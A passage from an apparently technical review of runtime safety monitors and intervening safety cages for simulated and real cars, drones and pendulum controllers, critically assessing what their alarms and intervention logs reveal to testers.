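The monitor takes the last three readings, predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead with a simple linear formula, and compares the prediction with stored examples from earlier simulated runs:

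score = (distance to nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to nearest safe example)²

A low score means that the predicted state looks more like the unsafe examples. To decide how low a score should trigger the alarm, the researchers scored each of their 50 unsafe runs against the other 49 and the safe examples. When these 50 scores are sorted from lowest to highest, a new score can fall in any of 51 positions before, between and after them. If the next unsafe flight comes from the same range of aircraft and manoeuvres, its score is equally likely to fall in each position.

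Suppose the pilot accepts a miss rate of 10 per cent. With N unsafe examples and an accepted miss rate of ε (the Greek letter epsilon), the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

Here that is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so k is 46. The next unsafe flight has at least a 46 in 51 chance, about 90 per cent, of scoring at or below the 46th value and so raising an alarm. The calculation needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it does need enough examples. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. To guarantee a lower rate, the monitor would have to raise an alarm all the time.

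The researchers built the monitor ten times from different sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 simulated flights. The miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit, but the guarantee covers only recall, not false alarms. It also doesn't hold if the real aircraft behaves unlike the simulated ones, or if a new fault produces a kind of unsafe state that the 50 examples don't include. The second condition is a serious limitation for testers looking for unknown faults.

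A simpler monitor raised fewer needless alarms at the same accepted miss rate. It skipped the comparison with examples and applied the same calibration to the predicted sideways acceleration, so it used the safety rule directly. This result suggests that testers should use a computable invariant where one exists. Feldman and colleagues intend the learned score for cases without one, such as a limit that takes a long structural calculation to check.

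### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Ferreira and colleagues warned that unfamiliar data can be harmless and familiar data can be dangerous. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much this matters. The experiment compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach.

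- An operational design domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and tilt are within the range of a normal approach.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images. This one measures brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor checks whether the network is processing the image in its usual way. This one compares values inside the network with those from correct detections during training.

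The network was wrong on 20 per cent of 2,212 artificial images of 79 runways that were new to it. The researchers counted even a badly placed outline of the runway as an error. They report results as shares of all images, so readers can calculate precision and recall.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 20% | 22% | 23% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19% | 21% | 20% |
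| Out-of-model-scope | 11% | 38% | 20% |
| All three together | 41% | 24% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have a precision of about 20 per cent, because that is how often the network is wrong. The first two monitors were barely more precise. Knowing whether an image was unusual was almost useless for predicting whether the network would get it wrong. Only the monitor that examined the network's own processing did clearly better.

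The three monitors together caught nearly as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, but three monitors that rejected different images at random would also add up in this way. The combination's precision was only 24 per cent, which suggests that much of the gain came from rejecting more images.

The researchers then damaged the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. With the mildest noise, the network was wrong on 32 per cent of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all of these errors, but it also rejected nearly all the images that the network got right. With a medium level of one type of blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent, and the monitor caught only about one error in six, because that blur hardly changed the four properties it measures. The out-of-model-scope monitor, by contrast,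 did poorly on noise, which disrupts the internal values it depends on. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and this monitor caught about 6 per cent of the errors.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports something similar for cars. Measuring the novelty of the camera image barely helped predict failures. A monitor trained on labelled examples, using the driving network's internal representation of its plan, predicted them well, but for some kinds of error a simpler baseline without the internal data did better. In one task, predicting when the planned heading would differ by more than 10 degrees from that of the recorded human drive, the navigation command alone, such as "turn left", scored 0.795 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored this well because such differences are common in turns and rare on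 straight roads. A tester learns little from a detector that has only learned that turns are harder than straight roads.

### Who sets the threshold and the labels

The figures for all these detectors depend on the researchers' own choices. Grewal and colleagues fitted a statistical curve to the uncertainty scores from sunny drives to find the threshold that should give a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. This is more systematic than choosing a threshold by looking at a histogram, but they tried five rates and reported each detector at the one that worked best for it. A tester with a new vehicle wouldn't know the best rate in advance and would probably get somewhat worse results.

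Khatiri and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 after looking at the errors on their normal training data, most of which were below 0.05. Thirty-nine of the windows, all from four flights, exceeded the threshold. The researchers examined them, decided that the drone really had been uncertain, and reported a false-alarm rate of zero on the training data. They may well have been right, but they had built the detector themselves and decided that its alarms were correct only after it had raised them.

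The labels of the 731 test flights raise the same concern. The three labellers disagreed on 10.5 per cent of flights in the first dataset and 6.5 per cent in the second, mostly borderline cases, so they applied the definitions consistently. But they also helped design the detector, which looks for erratic headings, and they labelled a flight uncertain if its path looked erratic. Some of the 96 per cent precision reflects the similarity between these two criteria. Labels from pilots unfamiliar with Superialist would provide a better test.

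Data from outside the team would also help. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) provides 1,396 logs, covering more than 52 hours of real PX4 flights, in which the anomalies occurred naturally. Most earlier datasets relied on faults that researchers had injected into simulated data. The anomalies in *UAV-SEAD* concern the drone's estimates of its own position and motion, so the logs couldn't directly test a detector of hesitation, but researchers could use them to test whether other detectors work on unplanned faults.

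### What an alarm adds to a distance rule

The minimum-distance rule of the drone competitions measures how close the drone came to an obstacle. Superialist's first alarm came about 45 seconds before the near miss, when the drone began to hesitate. If the cause is in the avoidance software, the log from that moment is probably more useful for finding it than the log from the near miss. The alarm also doesn't require a map of the obstacles, which testers may not have for a real flight.

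An alarm can also draw attention to a flight that ended well. Superialist flagged 17 flights in the first dataset and 42 in the second that the labellers considered safe. In most of these flights the drone did hesitate, and a developer would want to know that it hesitated in front of two boxes before finding its way. It is unclear how many of these flights a distance rule would have missed. At least 17 flights in the first dataset and 61 in the second came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle and were still labelled safe, so the competition rule might have flagged all of the flights that Superialist did.

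Superialist raised no alarm on 12 of the 25 unsafe flights in the first dataset and 18 of the 138 in the second. In many of these, the drone chose a bad route and flew it without hesitation. A distance rule catches such flights easily, so simulator testers have little reason to stop using one.

Alarms may be most valuable for choosing what to test next. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, which forecasts where a simulated car could be in the next moments, picks out likely near misses and then tries many small variations of the scenario around each one. It exposed 38 per cent more failures than an existing failure predictor and 129 per cent more than a random approach, and was faster than both. Several of the failures counted may share one cause, though.

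## Simulated driving with a cage that intervenes

The detectors in the previous section raised alarms but did not intervene. A cage that intervenes prevents some of the crashes that testers would otherwise see, so the testers depend more on its log. Most experiments with such cages count the accidents prevented, but some of the results also show how much testers can learn about the controller from a log.

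### The thresholds of the highway cages

Kuutti and colleagues put two cages between their network and the pedals, one for time headway and one for time-to-collision. At every control step, each cage calculates a minimum braking level from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The car then applies the strongest braking from the network or either cage, as in the earlier motorway example. The 2019 study shows the thresholds only in a graph, but *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) gives the formulas for the same cages.

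| Time headway (s) | Minimum braking | Time-to-collision (s) | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.6 | 0 | above 2.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | 1 − 0.5 × headway | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.25 − 0.5 × time-to-collision |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.5 − headway | 1.0 to 1.5 | 2 − time-to-collision |
| 0.5 or less | 1 | 1.0 or less | 1 |

The cages are unlatched, since the formulas contain no separate rule for release. The cages recalculate 25 times a second, and the network regains control as soon as its own braking is at least as strong as both minimums.

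### One approach to a slower car

In an invented example, a car drives at 30 metres per second towards another moving at a steady 20. Because of a fault, the network neither brakes nor accelerates. For simplicity, the car holds its speed unless a cage brakes, and full braking slows it at 8 metres per second squared.

At a gap of 60 metres the headway is 2 seconds and the time-to-collision is 6 seconds, so neither cage acts. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. At 48 metres the headway reaches 1.6 seconds, and the headway cage requires braking of 0.2.

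| Seconds after the cage first acts | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Headway (s) | Braking by the cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 30.0 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 38.9 | 27.9 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 32.3 | 25.2 | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 22.3 | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 1.41 | 0.30 |

After about 4.8 seconds the headway is above 1.6 again and the headway cage stops intervening. The car is now slower than the one ahead, so the gap is growing. The time-to-collision cage never acts, because the time-to-collision stays above 4.7 seconds. Without the headway cage, the time-to-collision cage would have started to brake at a gap of 25 metres.

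At 25 steps a second, this one approach adds about 120 overridden commands to the log. If the network had braked at 0.4 from the 48-metre mark, the log would be empty, even though the headway would still have dropped to about 1.45 seconds. The log records only the moments when the network brakes less than the cages require, so a tester who wants to know how often the car gets too close also needs a monitor.

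### The same network with and without cages

Both networks in the 2019 study learned by imitating the simulator's built-in driver, which aims to stay two seconds behind the car in front. The training data came from dry roads and contained no emergency braking. The deep network had three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Kuutti and colleagues made the shallow network too small, with one layer of 10 neurons, so that it would drive poorly and the cages would intervene more often.

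Each test consisted of 10 hours of simulated driving in five-minute episodes, on surfaces from dry to slippery. The car in front varied its speed at random and braked hard about once an hour, at 3 to 6 metres per second squared.

| Network | Cages | Collisions | Overridden commands | Shortest headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | on | 0 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Shallow | off | 6 | – | 0 |
| Shallow | on | 0 | 360 | 0.78 |
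| Shallow, retrained | on | 0 | 198 | 1.15 |

When the car in front braked hard, the shallow network began to slow, met inputs unlike any in its training data, and then accelerated until it crashed. With the cages on, it never crashed. The 360 commands the cages overrode add up to 14.4 seconds, or 0.04 per cent of the driving time.

This part of the experiment compares accidents with the cages on and off, using the same network. The researchers didn't count faults. For this particular fault, the cages made little difference to a tester, because either six crashes or 360 log entries would have been noticeable. The researchers suggest using the interventions to find the situations in which a network fails, but leave that to future work. They don't say whether the car in front made the same manoeuvres in both tests, so nobody can match each crash to the interventions that would have prevented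 it.

Kuutti and colleagues take the zero in the deep network's row as a sign that the cages don't disturb a competent driver. But this network's headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, and its smallest gap and highest closing speed imply a time-to-collision of at least 2.7 seconds. Both values are outside the range where the cages intervene, so the test can't show how the cages would affect a competent driver who has to get close to the car ahead.

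### Interventions as a training signal

Every override pairs a situation with the braking the cage required, so it can serve as a training example. Kuutti and colleagues added these examples to the original data and trained the shallow network further. Overridden commands fell by 45 per cent, from 360 to 198. They tested the retrained network only with the cages on, so it is unclear whether it would still have crashed without them.

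In the 2021 study, the cages were active from the start of training. The networks learned by trial and reward, with the highest reward at a headway of two seconds. A penalty subtracted 0.1 points for each control step in which the car breached a cage's limits. The researchers trained three versions of a deep network: one without cages, one with cages and the penalty, and one with cages but no penalty. They also trained a shallow network with and without cages.

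During training, the deep network without cages crashed 30 times. The one with cages and the penalty never crashed and was the first to reach the best reward level, though all three deep versions ended at about the same level.

For the final tests, the researchers switched the cages off and put each network through 120 scenarios of up to five minutes.

| Network | Cages during training | Collisions | Shortest headway (s) |
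|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | no | 0 | 1.53 |
| Deep | yes | 0 | 1.69 |
| Shallow | no | 120 | 0 |
| Shallow | yes | 0 | 0.79 |

The shallow network crashed in every scenario when trained without cages and never crashed when trained with them. For the deep networks, the difference was small and depended on the measure. The one trained with cages kept a longer minimum headway but a shorter minimum distance, 13.4 metres compared with 15.3.

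The researchers then trained another program to drive the car in front and make the headway as short as possible. Both deep networks stayed at a safe distance. The shallow network without cage training kept crashing. The one with cage training avoided collisions, though the car in front got much closer to it when allowed to drive more slowly than in training.

These results concern safer driving rather than fault finding, but the tests with the cages off are still useful to a tester. A headway of 0.79 seconds is far below the cage's limit, and the cage would require braking of 0.71 at that point. The shallow network therefore entered at least one unsafe state, even though it had no collisions. A cage that only observed could have recorded any moments when the network braked too little.

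### A Simplex design around learned controllers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested cages on two physical machines, a pendulum and a small rover. In both, the complex controller is a neural network that shares a chip with the simple controller. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, keeps a failure of the network from affecting the simple controller.

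The pendulum is a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm, and the controller has to keep it upright. Every 2 milliseconds, the program that switches between the two controllers calculates an instability index:

index = xᵀPx

Here x is a list of four numbers, the angles of the arm and the rod and the speeds at which they change. P is a table of weights that the researchers chose so that the simple controller can recover from any state with an index below 1. The design is latched, so the simple controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands back control only when the index falls below 0.1. The simple controller also takes over if the network's output arrives too late.

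A bad command could carry the rod out of the recoverable region between two checks. To rule this out, the program would have to check the predicted next state instead of the current one. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because their estimate of the region was cautious and computing time was short. The slowest of 10,000 control cycles took 3.98 milliseconds, and the limit was 4. They report that the rod never left the region this way.

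The rover drives down a corridor about 20 metres long and uses LiDAR to measure the distance ahead and to both sides. Three zones surround the rover. The cage limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle is in the outer zone and to 1 metre per second when one is in the middle zone. If an obstacle is in the inner zone, the cage stops the rover, and a person has to confirm before the network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the cage ordered a stop within one LiDAR cycle, which is 100 milliseconds.

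In normal operation the network can't output a speed above 1 metre per second, so the limits in the outer two zones never change a command. The rover could drift towards a wall on every run, and a log of interventions would stay empty until the rover had to stop.

To imitate an attacker, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still finished the course without a stop, but now the cage slowed it in both bends and on the straight, where it was weaving. The researchers think it weaved because the network had never driven so fast in training, and they note that it also weaves at normal speed, only less visibly. This is the closest the study comes to fault finding, because an intervention on a straight, empty stretch of corridor is a good clue that the controller is unstable.

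Otherwise, the study demonstrates accident prevention with a few example runs. It includes no matching run with the cage off, so it can't show how many collisions the cage prevented. Three of the seven authors also have financial ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

### One driving system with several safety features

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. In a simulator, they tested openpilot, driver-assistance software that people use in real cars. They injected faults into what the software perceived, such as a wrong distance to the car ahead or a wrong lane curve. They ran each combination of fault type and safety features about 120 times.

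With no safety features, every run with an injected fault ended in an accident (a collision or lane departure). When only the distance was falsified, automatic emergency braking prevented all of the accidents if it had its own sensor, but only 19 per cent if it used the falsified distance. With the falsified distance, the brake activated in only 19 per cent of runs, so a tester who relied on its log would have missed the faults in the rest.

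Chen and colleagues counted prevented accidents, not faults, but some of their observations show how a cage can hide a fault. In the runs without safety features, they noticed that openpilot stopped recognising the car ahead once it was within about 2 metres, and accelerated into it. This fault was separate from the one they had injected. The independent brake prevented all of these collisions. If it stopped the car well short of 2 metres, testers who always left it on would never have seen the acceleration.

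An intervention can also point to the wrong cause. When the researchers falsified the curve of the lane, every run without safety features ended outside the lane. Automatic braking can't steer, but it prevented about 40 per cent of these accidents because the car happened to accelerate towards the one in front, and the brake stopped it before it left the lane. The log would show an emergency stop behind another car, and a tester would probably start by examining the distance measurement, although the fault was in the steering.

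The study also includes 120 runs without injected faults. In 19 of them, the car broke a safety rule by following too closely or driving too near the lane markings, and 12 runs ended in an accident. Ten of those accidents happened when the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. In the other five scenarios, nine runs broke a safety rule but only two ended in an accident.

### What an intervention log can tell a tester

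The most useful information in a log is often where the interventions happen. In the highway study, they should cluster around the emergency stops, because the shallow network drove well in ordinary traffic. Developers can use that pattern to see which situations are missing from the training data.

Testers have to group the entries into separate occasions before they can judge how often the cage acts. Kuutti and colleagues report 360 overridden commands but not how many occasions these came from. The overrides could come from three long approaches like the one in the example or from dozens of brief corrections. A high share of overridden steps is informative even without grouping. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the cage overrode one version of a learned pendulum controller on 80.6 per cent of steps, which means the cage was doing most of the controlling even if the pendulum looked steady.

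The log can also show how late the controller was. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the deceleration needed to avoid hitting it is

deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

In the worked example, the required deceleration is 100 / 96, or about 1 metre per second squared, when the cage first acts. A car with the same closing speed and a gap of 15 metres would need 3.3 metres per second squared. Testers can sort the interventions by this number and start with those that required the hardest braking.

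The log doesn't show whether the controller would have recovered without the cage. In the example, the network might have started to brake one second later, at a gap of 38 metres. Half the full braking force would then have been enough to match the other car's speed within 12.5 metres. The log entries would look the same at first whether the network was slightly late or would never have braked. Its later outputs don't show which was the case, because once the cage has slowed the car, the network is responding to a safer situation.

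In a simulator, testers can compare the cage's response with the controller's by saving the state at the first override and continuing from it once with each. In a two-car example from *Slow Down, Move Over*, a deliberately faulty controller drove into the car ahead. The proper response at the moment of the alarm would have avoided the collision.

### Interventions that were not needed

Some interventions reveal a flaw in the cage rather than in the controller. The headway cage ignores the closing speed. Suppose a faster car overtakes and pulls in ahead, leaving a headway of 1.2 seconds. The gap is already growing, yet the formula requires a braking of 0.4. This never happened in the scenarios of Kuutti and colleagues, which had a single lane and no one cutting in. It would probably happen often on a real motorway, and a tester would have to separate these interventions from those the network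 caused.

Designers can avoid such interventions by narrowing the cage's limits, but the cage then acts later. Nesti and colleagues narrowed the rover's side zones because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They recorded no false stops in their tests. Ferreira and colleagues describe other researchers who ran the same simulated scenarios with and without a safety component to find both the failures it prevented and its needless interventions.

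Unneeded or badly chosen interventions can also cause new accidents. Chen and colleagues tried a learned safety component that took over the pedals and steering. In runs with a falsified distance, it cut forward collisions from 82.5 to 1.7 per cent, but lane departures rose from 17.5 to 65.8 per cent. A tester who saw only the final outcome might blame the driving software for accidents that the safety component caused.

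Safety features can also interfere with each other. With both distance and lane faults, a simulated human driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents. When automatic braking and a limiter on extreme commands were added, the figure dropped to between 50 and 52 per cent. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the limiter caused the drop, because the driver and limiter without the brake prevented only 38 per cent, so adding the brake helped. They instead blame the brake, which overrides the driver. Testers who want to know which feature caused a problem have to switch them off one at a time.

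Cages can also miss faults opposite to the ones they correct. The highway cages can only add braking, so they cannot detect a controller that brakes too hard. In a run without injected faults, openpilot slowed from 21.7 to 9.6 metres per second in under five seconds as it came up behind a slower car, and a forward-collision cage would have recorded nothing. Chen and colleagues consider this braking a risk for rear-end collisions in dense traffic.

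### Controllers that rely on the cage

The warning that controllers may come to depend on a safety layer is based on *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Researchers trained 880 controllers for a pendulum and for spacecraft docking, then tested them with the layer on and off. The table shows the share of successful attempts for one learning method and one type of safety layer.

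| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success, layer on | Success, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

The researchers conclude that controllers sometimes come to depend on the layer, and that a penalty makes this less likely. They trained ten controllers for each combination of settings, each from a different random starting point. Chance had a large effect, since some controllers became dependent while others with the same settings did not.

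This makes the results of the 2021 highway study less certain. Its networks trained with cages drove well with the cages off, but Kuutti and colleagues appear to have trained each version only once. They also give no driving results for the version trained with cages but no penalty, which is most likely to have become dependent on the cages.

*Learning When to Act* reports a related result for a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor drone. A measure of how far the drone strayed from its target state rose from 2.33 to 6.99 when the researchers removed the safety override and its penalty. Because they removed both together, we can't tell whether the increase came from dependence on the cage or from the loss of a useful training signal.

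A log of frequent interventions could hint that a controller relies on its cage even before anyone tests it with the cage off.

### The comparison that is missing

A brief search turned up no experiment that tests the same controller with the cage on and off and counts the faults found each way. Kuutti et al. and Chen et al. each ran the same software both ways, but they counted accidents rather than faults. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses the alarms to find errors in a controller's code, as a step towards correcting it, but it gives worked examples rather than a count of the errors found.

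Such an experiment could use existing technology. Researchers could plant a known set of faults in a driving program, one at a time, and run the same scenarios with the cage off, with it only observing, and with it intervening. One group of testers would see only how each run ended, and another would also get the log. Researchers would count the planted faults that each group identified in the same working time. Testers would have to name the cause, not just flag the run, because a correct alarm can still lead them to the wrong part of the software, as the steering fault in openpilot shows.

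## Trials with real vehicles and aircraft

Several teams have tried safety cages and monitors on full-size cars and on drones. The trials are small, and most show only that a device worked in a few prepared situations. Some also exposed problems, often in the cage or monitor itself, that a simulator could easily have missed because its sensor data arrive on time and contain only the errors that researchers put there.

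### The Connected Dependability Cage

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have worked on "dependability cages" for vehicles since 2018. The current version, described in *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), has two safety monitors on the vehicle and a link to a control centre, where a person can watch several vehicles and take over if necessary. The whole system is a safety cage because an alarm can make the car brake.

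The function monitor checks whether the car's perception programs agree. One program finds objects in camera images and another in LiDAR data, and each lists the type, size and distance of every object it finds. The monitor compares only the objects in a zone around the car, which it calculates from the car's size, speed, steering angle and braking distance. Comparing the full lists would raise many needless alarms, because LiDAR usually covers a larger area than a camera.

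The zone grows quickly with speed. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 3.9 metres to stop from 20 km/h, but only about 0.24 metres from 5 km/h. If the zone depended on braking distance alone, a box 3 metres ahead would be inside it only at the higher speed.

The anomaly monitor uses autoencoders or similar networks to check whether a camera image resembles the data used to train the perception programs. Aslam and colleagues give the example of a cyclist doing a wheelie, because the training data may contain thousands of bicycles but none in that position.

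An alarm from either monitor also starts a recording, which developers can use to find the fault and to retrain the perception programs. Recording only when there is an alarm keeps the amount of data manageable, since the test vehicle's sensors produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre.

### The trials of 2023 and 2024

In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of the cage for a parcel-delivery vehicle. It stopped the vehicle if the LiDAR detected an obstacle in the zone or if a camera image was too blurred to use. The cage was latched, so only a person could release the emergency brake. It had no anomaly monitor and didn't compare perception programs.

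The researchers first used a small model car in the laboratory. The cage stopped the car when an obstacle was in its zone and when leaves covered the front camera. They then used PLUTO, a full-size electric vehicle with eight LiDAR sensors and four cameras, on a test track in Braunschweig.

Using more sensors added noise, including "ghost points", which are LiDAR readings that don't come from a real obstacle. To prevent needless emergency stops, the researchers filtered the points by height and grouped the rest into clusters. PLUTO then drove several laps of the track without a needless stop. The researchers also drove it towards a stationary obstacle at 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the settings until it always stopped at least 1 metre short.

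This work exposed flaws in the cage, not in the driving software. Fixing them still helps testers, because a cage that brakes for ghost points fills its log with false alarms. But the researchers tuned and evaluated the cage on the same track, so it may not perform as well elsewhere. A filter that removes ghost points could also remove a small real object, and the researchers don't report testing for that. They do report that the height filter sometimes fails to separate the ground from everything else.

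In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) tested the comparison of camera and LiDAR by placing objects in front of a stationary model car and checking whether the function monitor raised an alarm.

| Object | Detected by | Inside the zone | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden figure of a pedestrian | LiDAR program only | no | no |
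| Wooden figure of a pedestrian | LiDAR program only | yes | yes |
| Traffic light | both programs | yes | no |

The monitor worked as designed in all three scenes, but in the first it did not report an error that a tester would want to know about. The camera program failed to detect a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm because the pedestrian was outside its zone, too far away to matter for braking. A version for testing could log such disagreements outside the zone without stopping the car.

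The monitor also raises no alarm if both programs miss the same object, because their lists still match. In this test, both programs used the same type of neural network, and the distances in both lists seem to have come from one LiDAR camera. If so, a wrong distance could have appeared in both lists without causing a disagreement.

### A poster and a person on the road

For the 2026 trial, Aslam and colleagues fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with a box of sensors on its roof and drove it in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld. They staged one scene for each monitor.

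In the first test, a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the road. The camera program classified the poster as a truck. The LiDAR program received only a few scattered points from the poster and didn't classify it as a vehicle. When the poster entered the zone, the function monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

A tester could learn from this alarm that the camera program mistakes a picture for a vehicle. The LiDAR program may need attention too, because it correctly reported no truck but didn't identify the solid box in the road as an object. The alarm alone doesn't show which program is at fault. In the full design, a majority of perception programs must confirm each object, and the car ignores any program whose output conflicts with the majority. The trial used only two programs, so there was no majority when their outputs differed.

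In the second scene, a person lay in the car's path. The training data included pedestrians, but none lying down. The anomaly monitor flagged the person, the car made an emergency stop and the recording started. The researchers retrained the perception program with the recording and repeated the scene. This time the program recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor triggered neither an alarm nor an emergency stop.

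In a qualitative evaluation, Aslam and colleagues show that each monitor responded correctly in its own staged scene, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. They tested the two monitors separately, so the trial can't show how they work together.

They also didn't test the fallback. In the full design, an anomaly alarm makes the car switch to a simpler perception program that doesn't use machine learning. It groups LiDAR points into clusters and classifies them by shape, for example rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The person lying on the road would have been a good test of this program, because they may not match a rule meant for standing people.

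### Why the missing alarm doesn't show safer driving

In the first run, the anomaly monitor's alarm stopped the car. Without that alarm, the person's safety depended on whether the perception program recognised them reliably and whether the driving software then braked in time. Aslam and colleagues report that the program recognised the person, but not whether the car would have stopped by itself. If the program had recognised the person in only some of the images, retraining could have made the car more dangerous.

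An anomaly monitor measures how unfamiliar a scene is, so its alarms can stop even if perception has not improved. Suppose developers add a recording of a person lying on the road to the monitor's reference data but make a mistake when they retrain the perception program. The monitor now classifies the scene as normal, the perception program still misses the person, and the car drives on without a warning.

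The repeated scene also closely resembled the one in the recording, so the network may have learned to recognise that person's clothes or that stretch of tarmac instead of people lying down in general. A better test would use different people, postures and lighting, and measure how far from the person the car stops. The developers would also have to repeat their older tests, because retraining on new images can make a network worse at recognising things it recognised before.

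### An anomaly detector on ordinary road images

Earlier work from the same university shows how much an anomaly monitor might miss. In *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested GANomaly, one of the methods the 2026 paper names for its anomaly monitor. GANomaly, a relative of the autoencoder, compresses an image, rebuilds it, compresses the rebuilt version and compares the two compressed versions.

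The researchers trained it on 6,239 real road images without riders, bicycles, motorcycles or trains. They then tested it on 902 similar images and 957 that contained at least one of these. They tried two ways of calculating the anomaly score.

| Scoring method | Unusual images flagged | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two different compression networks | 509 of 957 (53%) | 442 of 902 (49%) |
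| The same compression network twice | 3 of 957 (0.3%) | 16 of 902 (2%) |

The first method was barely better than chance, and the second missed almost all the anomalies. The network could reconstruct a motorcycle as well as the rest of the street, perhaps because motorcycles share many features with objects it had trained on. Some images were also poor tests because the unusual object was tiny or hidden.

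Habib and colleagues then reached an accuracy of 96 per cent by scaling the scores of ordinary and unusual images separately. This requires knowing in advance which images are unusual, which they acknowledge defeats the purpose of an anomaly detector. They conclude that GANomaly failed on these driving scenes, although it had worked on simple pictures of handwritten digits. The car-park trial had only one unusual scene, so it couldn't have revealed a weakness this large.

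### A geofence with its own sensors

NASA's Safeguard is a separate unit that keeps a drone inside permitted airspace. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues explain in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that most commercial geofences share the autopilot's sensors and processor, so an autopilot failure can disable the geofence too. They describe a 2010 incident in which an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a military drone, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington, D.C.

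Safeguard has its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and altimeter. It monitors the drone's position relative to areas where the drone must stay and areas it must avoid, each with a minimum and maximum altitude. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues mention rules that authorities want to enforce, such as staying below 400 feet and at least five miles from a commercial airport.

The unit gives two signals. The first warns the pilot or autopilot that the drone is approaching a boundary, and the second can end the flight, for example by cutting power to the motors. The second must come early enough for the falling drone to land inside the permitted area. A hypothetical drone flying at 10 metres per second at a height of 50 metres would fall for about 3.2 seconds without power and, ignoring air resistance, travel another 32 metres. Safeguard would therefore end the flight 32 metres before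 the boundary. The operator sets how much earlier the warning comes. With a factor of 1.5, it would come 48 metres before the boundary.

Before the flights, the developers tested the software on 500 differently shaped areas, with 200 points for each. They checked whether the program and a mathematically exact version gave the same result for whether each point was inside the area. Where the results differed, the developers checked that the point was very close to an edge, so that rounding errors had no practical effect.

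The team flew Safeguard on many multi-rotor drones. In some flights they left the termination signal unconnected, so Safeguard could warn but not end the flight. In others, Safeguard made the drone land or cut its power. They also flew an eight-rotor drone close to buildings to test Safeguard with poor satellite reception. They equipped this drone to use a second positioning system based on ground transmitters.

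Dill and colleagues describe these flights as checks that Safeguard works as intended. They don't report any autopilot fault that Safeguard exposed, or how often it missed a violation or raised a false alarm. Ancel (2024) describes later NASA flight tests for drones in cities. In those tests, the safety software also ran independently of the autopilot, and either the software or a pilot could carry out an emergency plan.

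### Monitors written in Copilot

NASA has also flown monitors written in Copilot, a programming language unrelated to the AI assistants of the same name. A programmer writes a safety condition in Copilot, and a compiler translates it into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors read messages from other components and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened.

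Scott and colleagues don't describe any anomaly that the monitors detected in flight.

Checks on the ground found several bugs in the Copilot compiler, which translates each monitor's condition into a C program. A tool built to check whether the C program always gives the same result as the original condition exposed them when run on Copilot's own test examples. One bug affected a function that should return 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The C version returned 1 for zero, so a monitor using it to check whether a drone was climbing would have treated a hovering drone as climbing. The developers have since fixed these bugs.

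The tool can't show that the condition is right. If a programmer writes a limit of 50 metres instead of 15, the C program will enforce the 50-metre limit.

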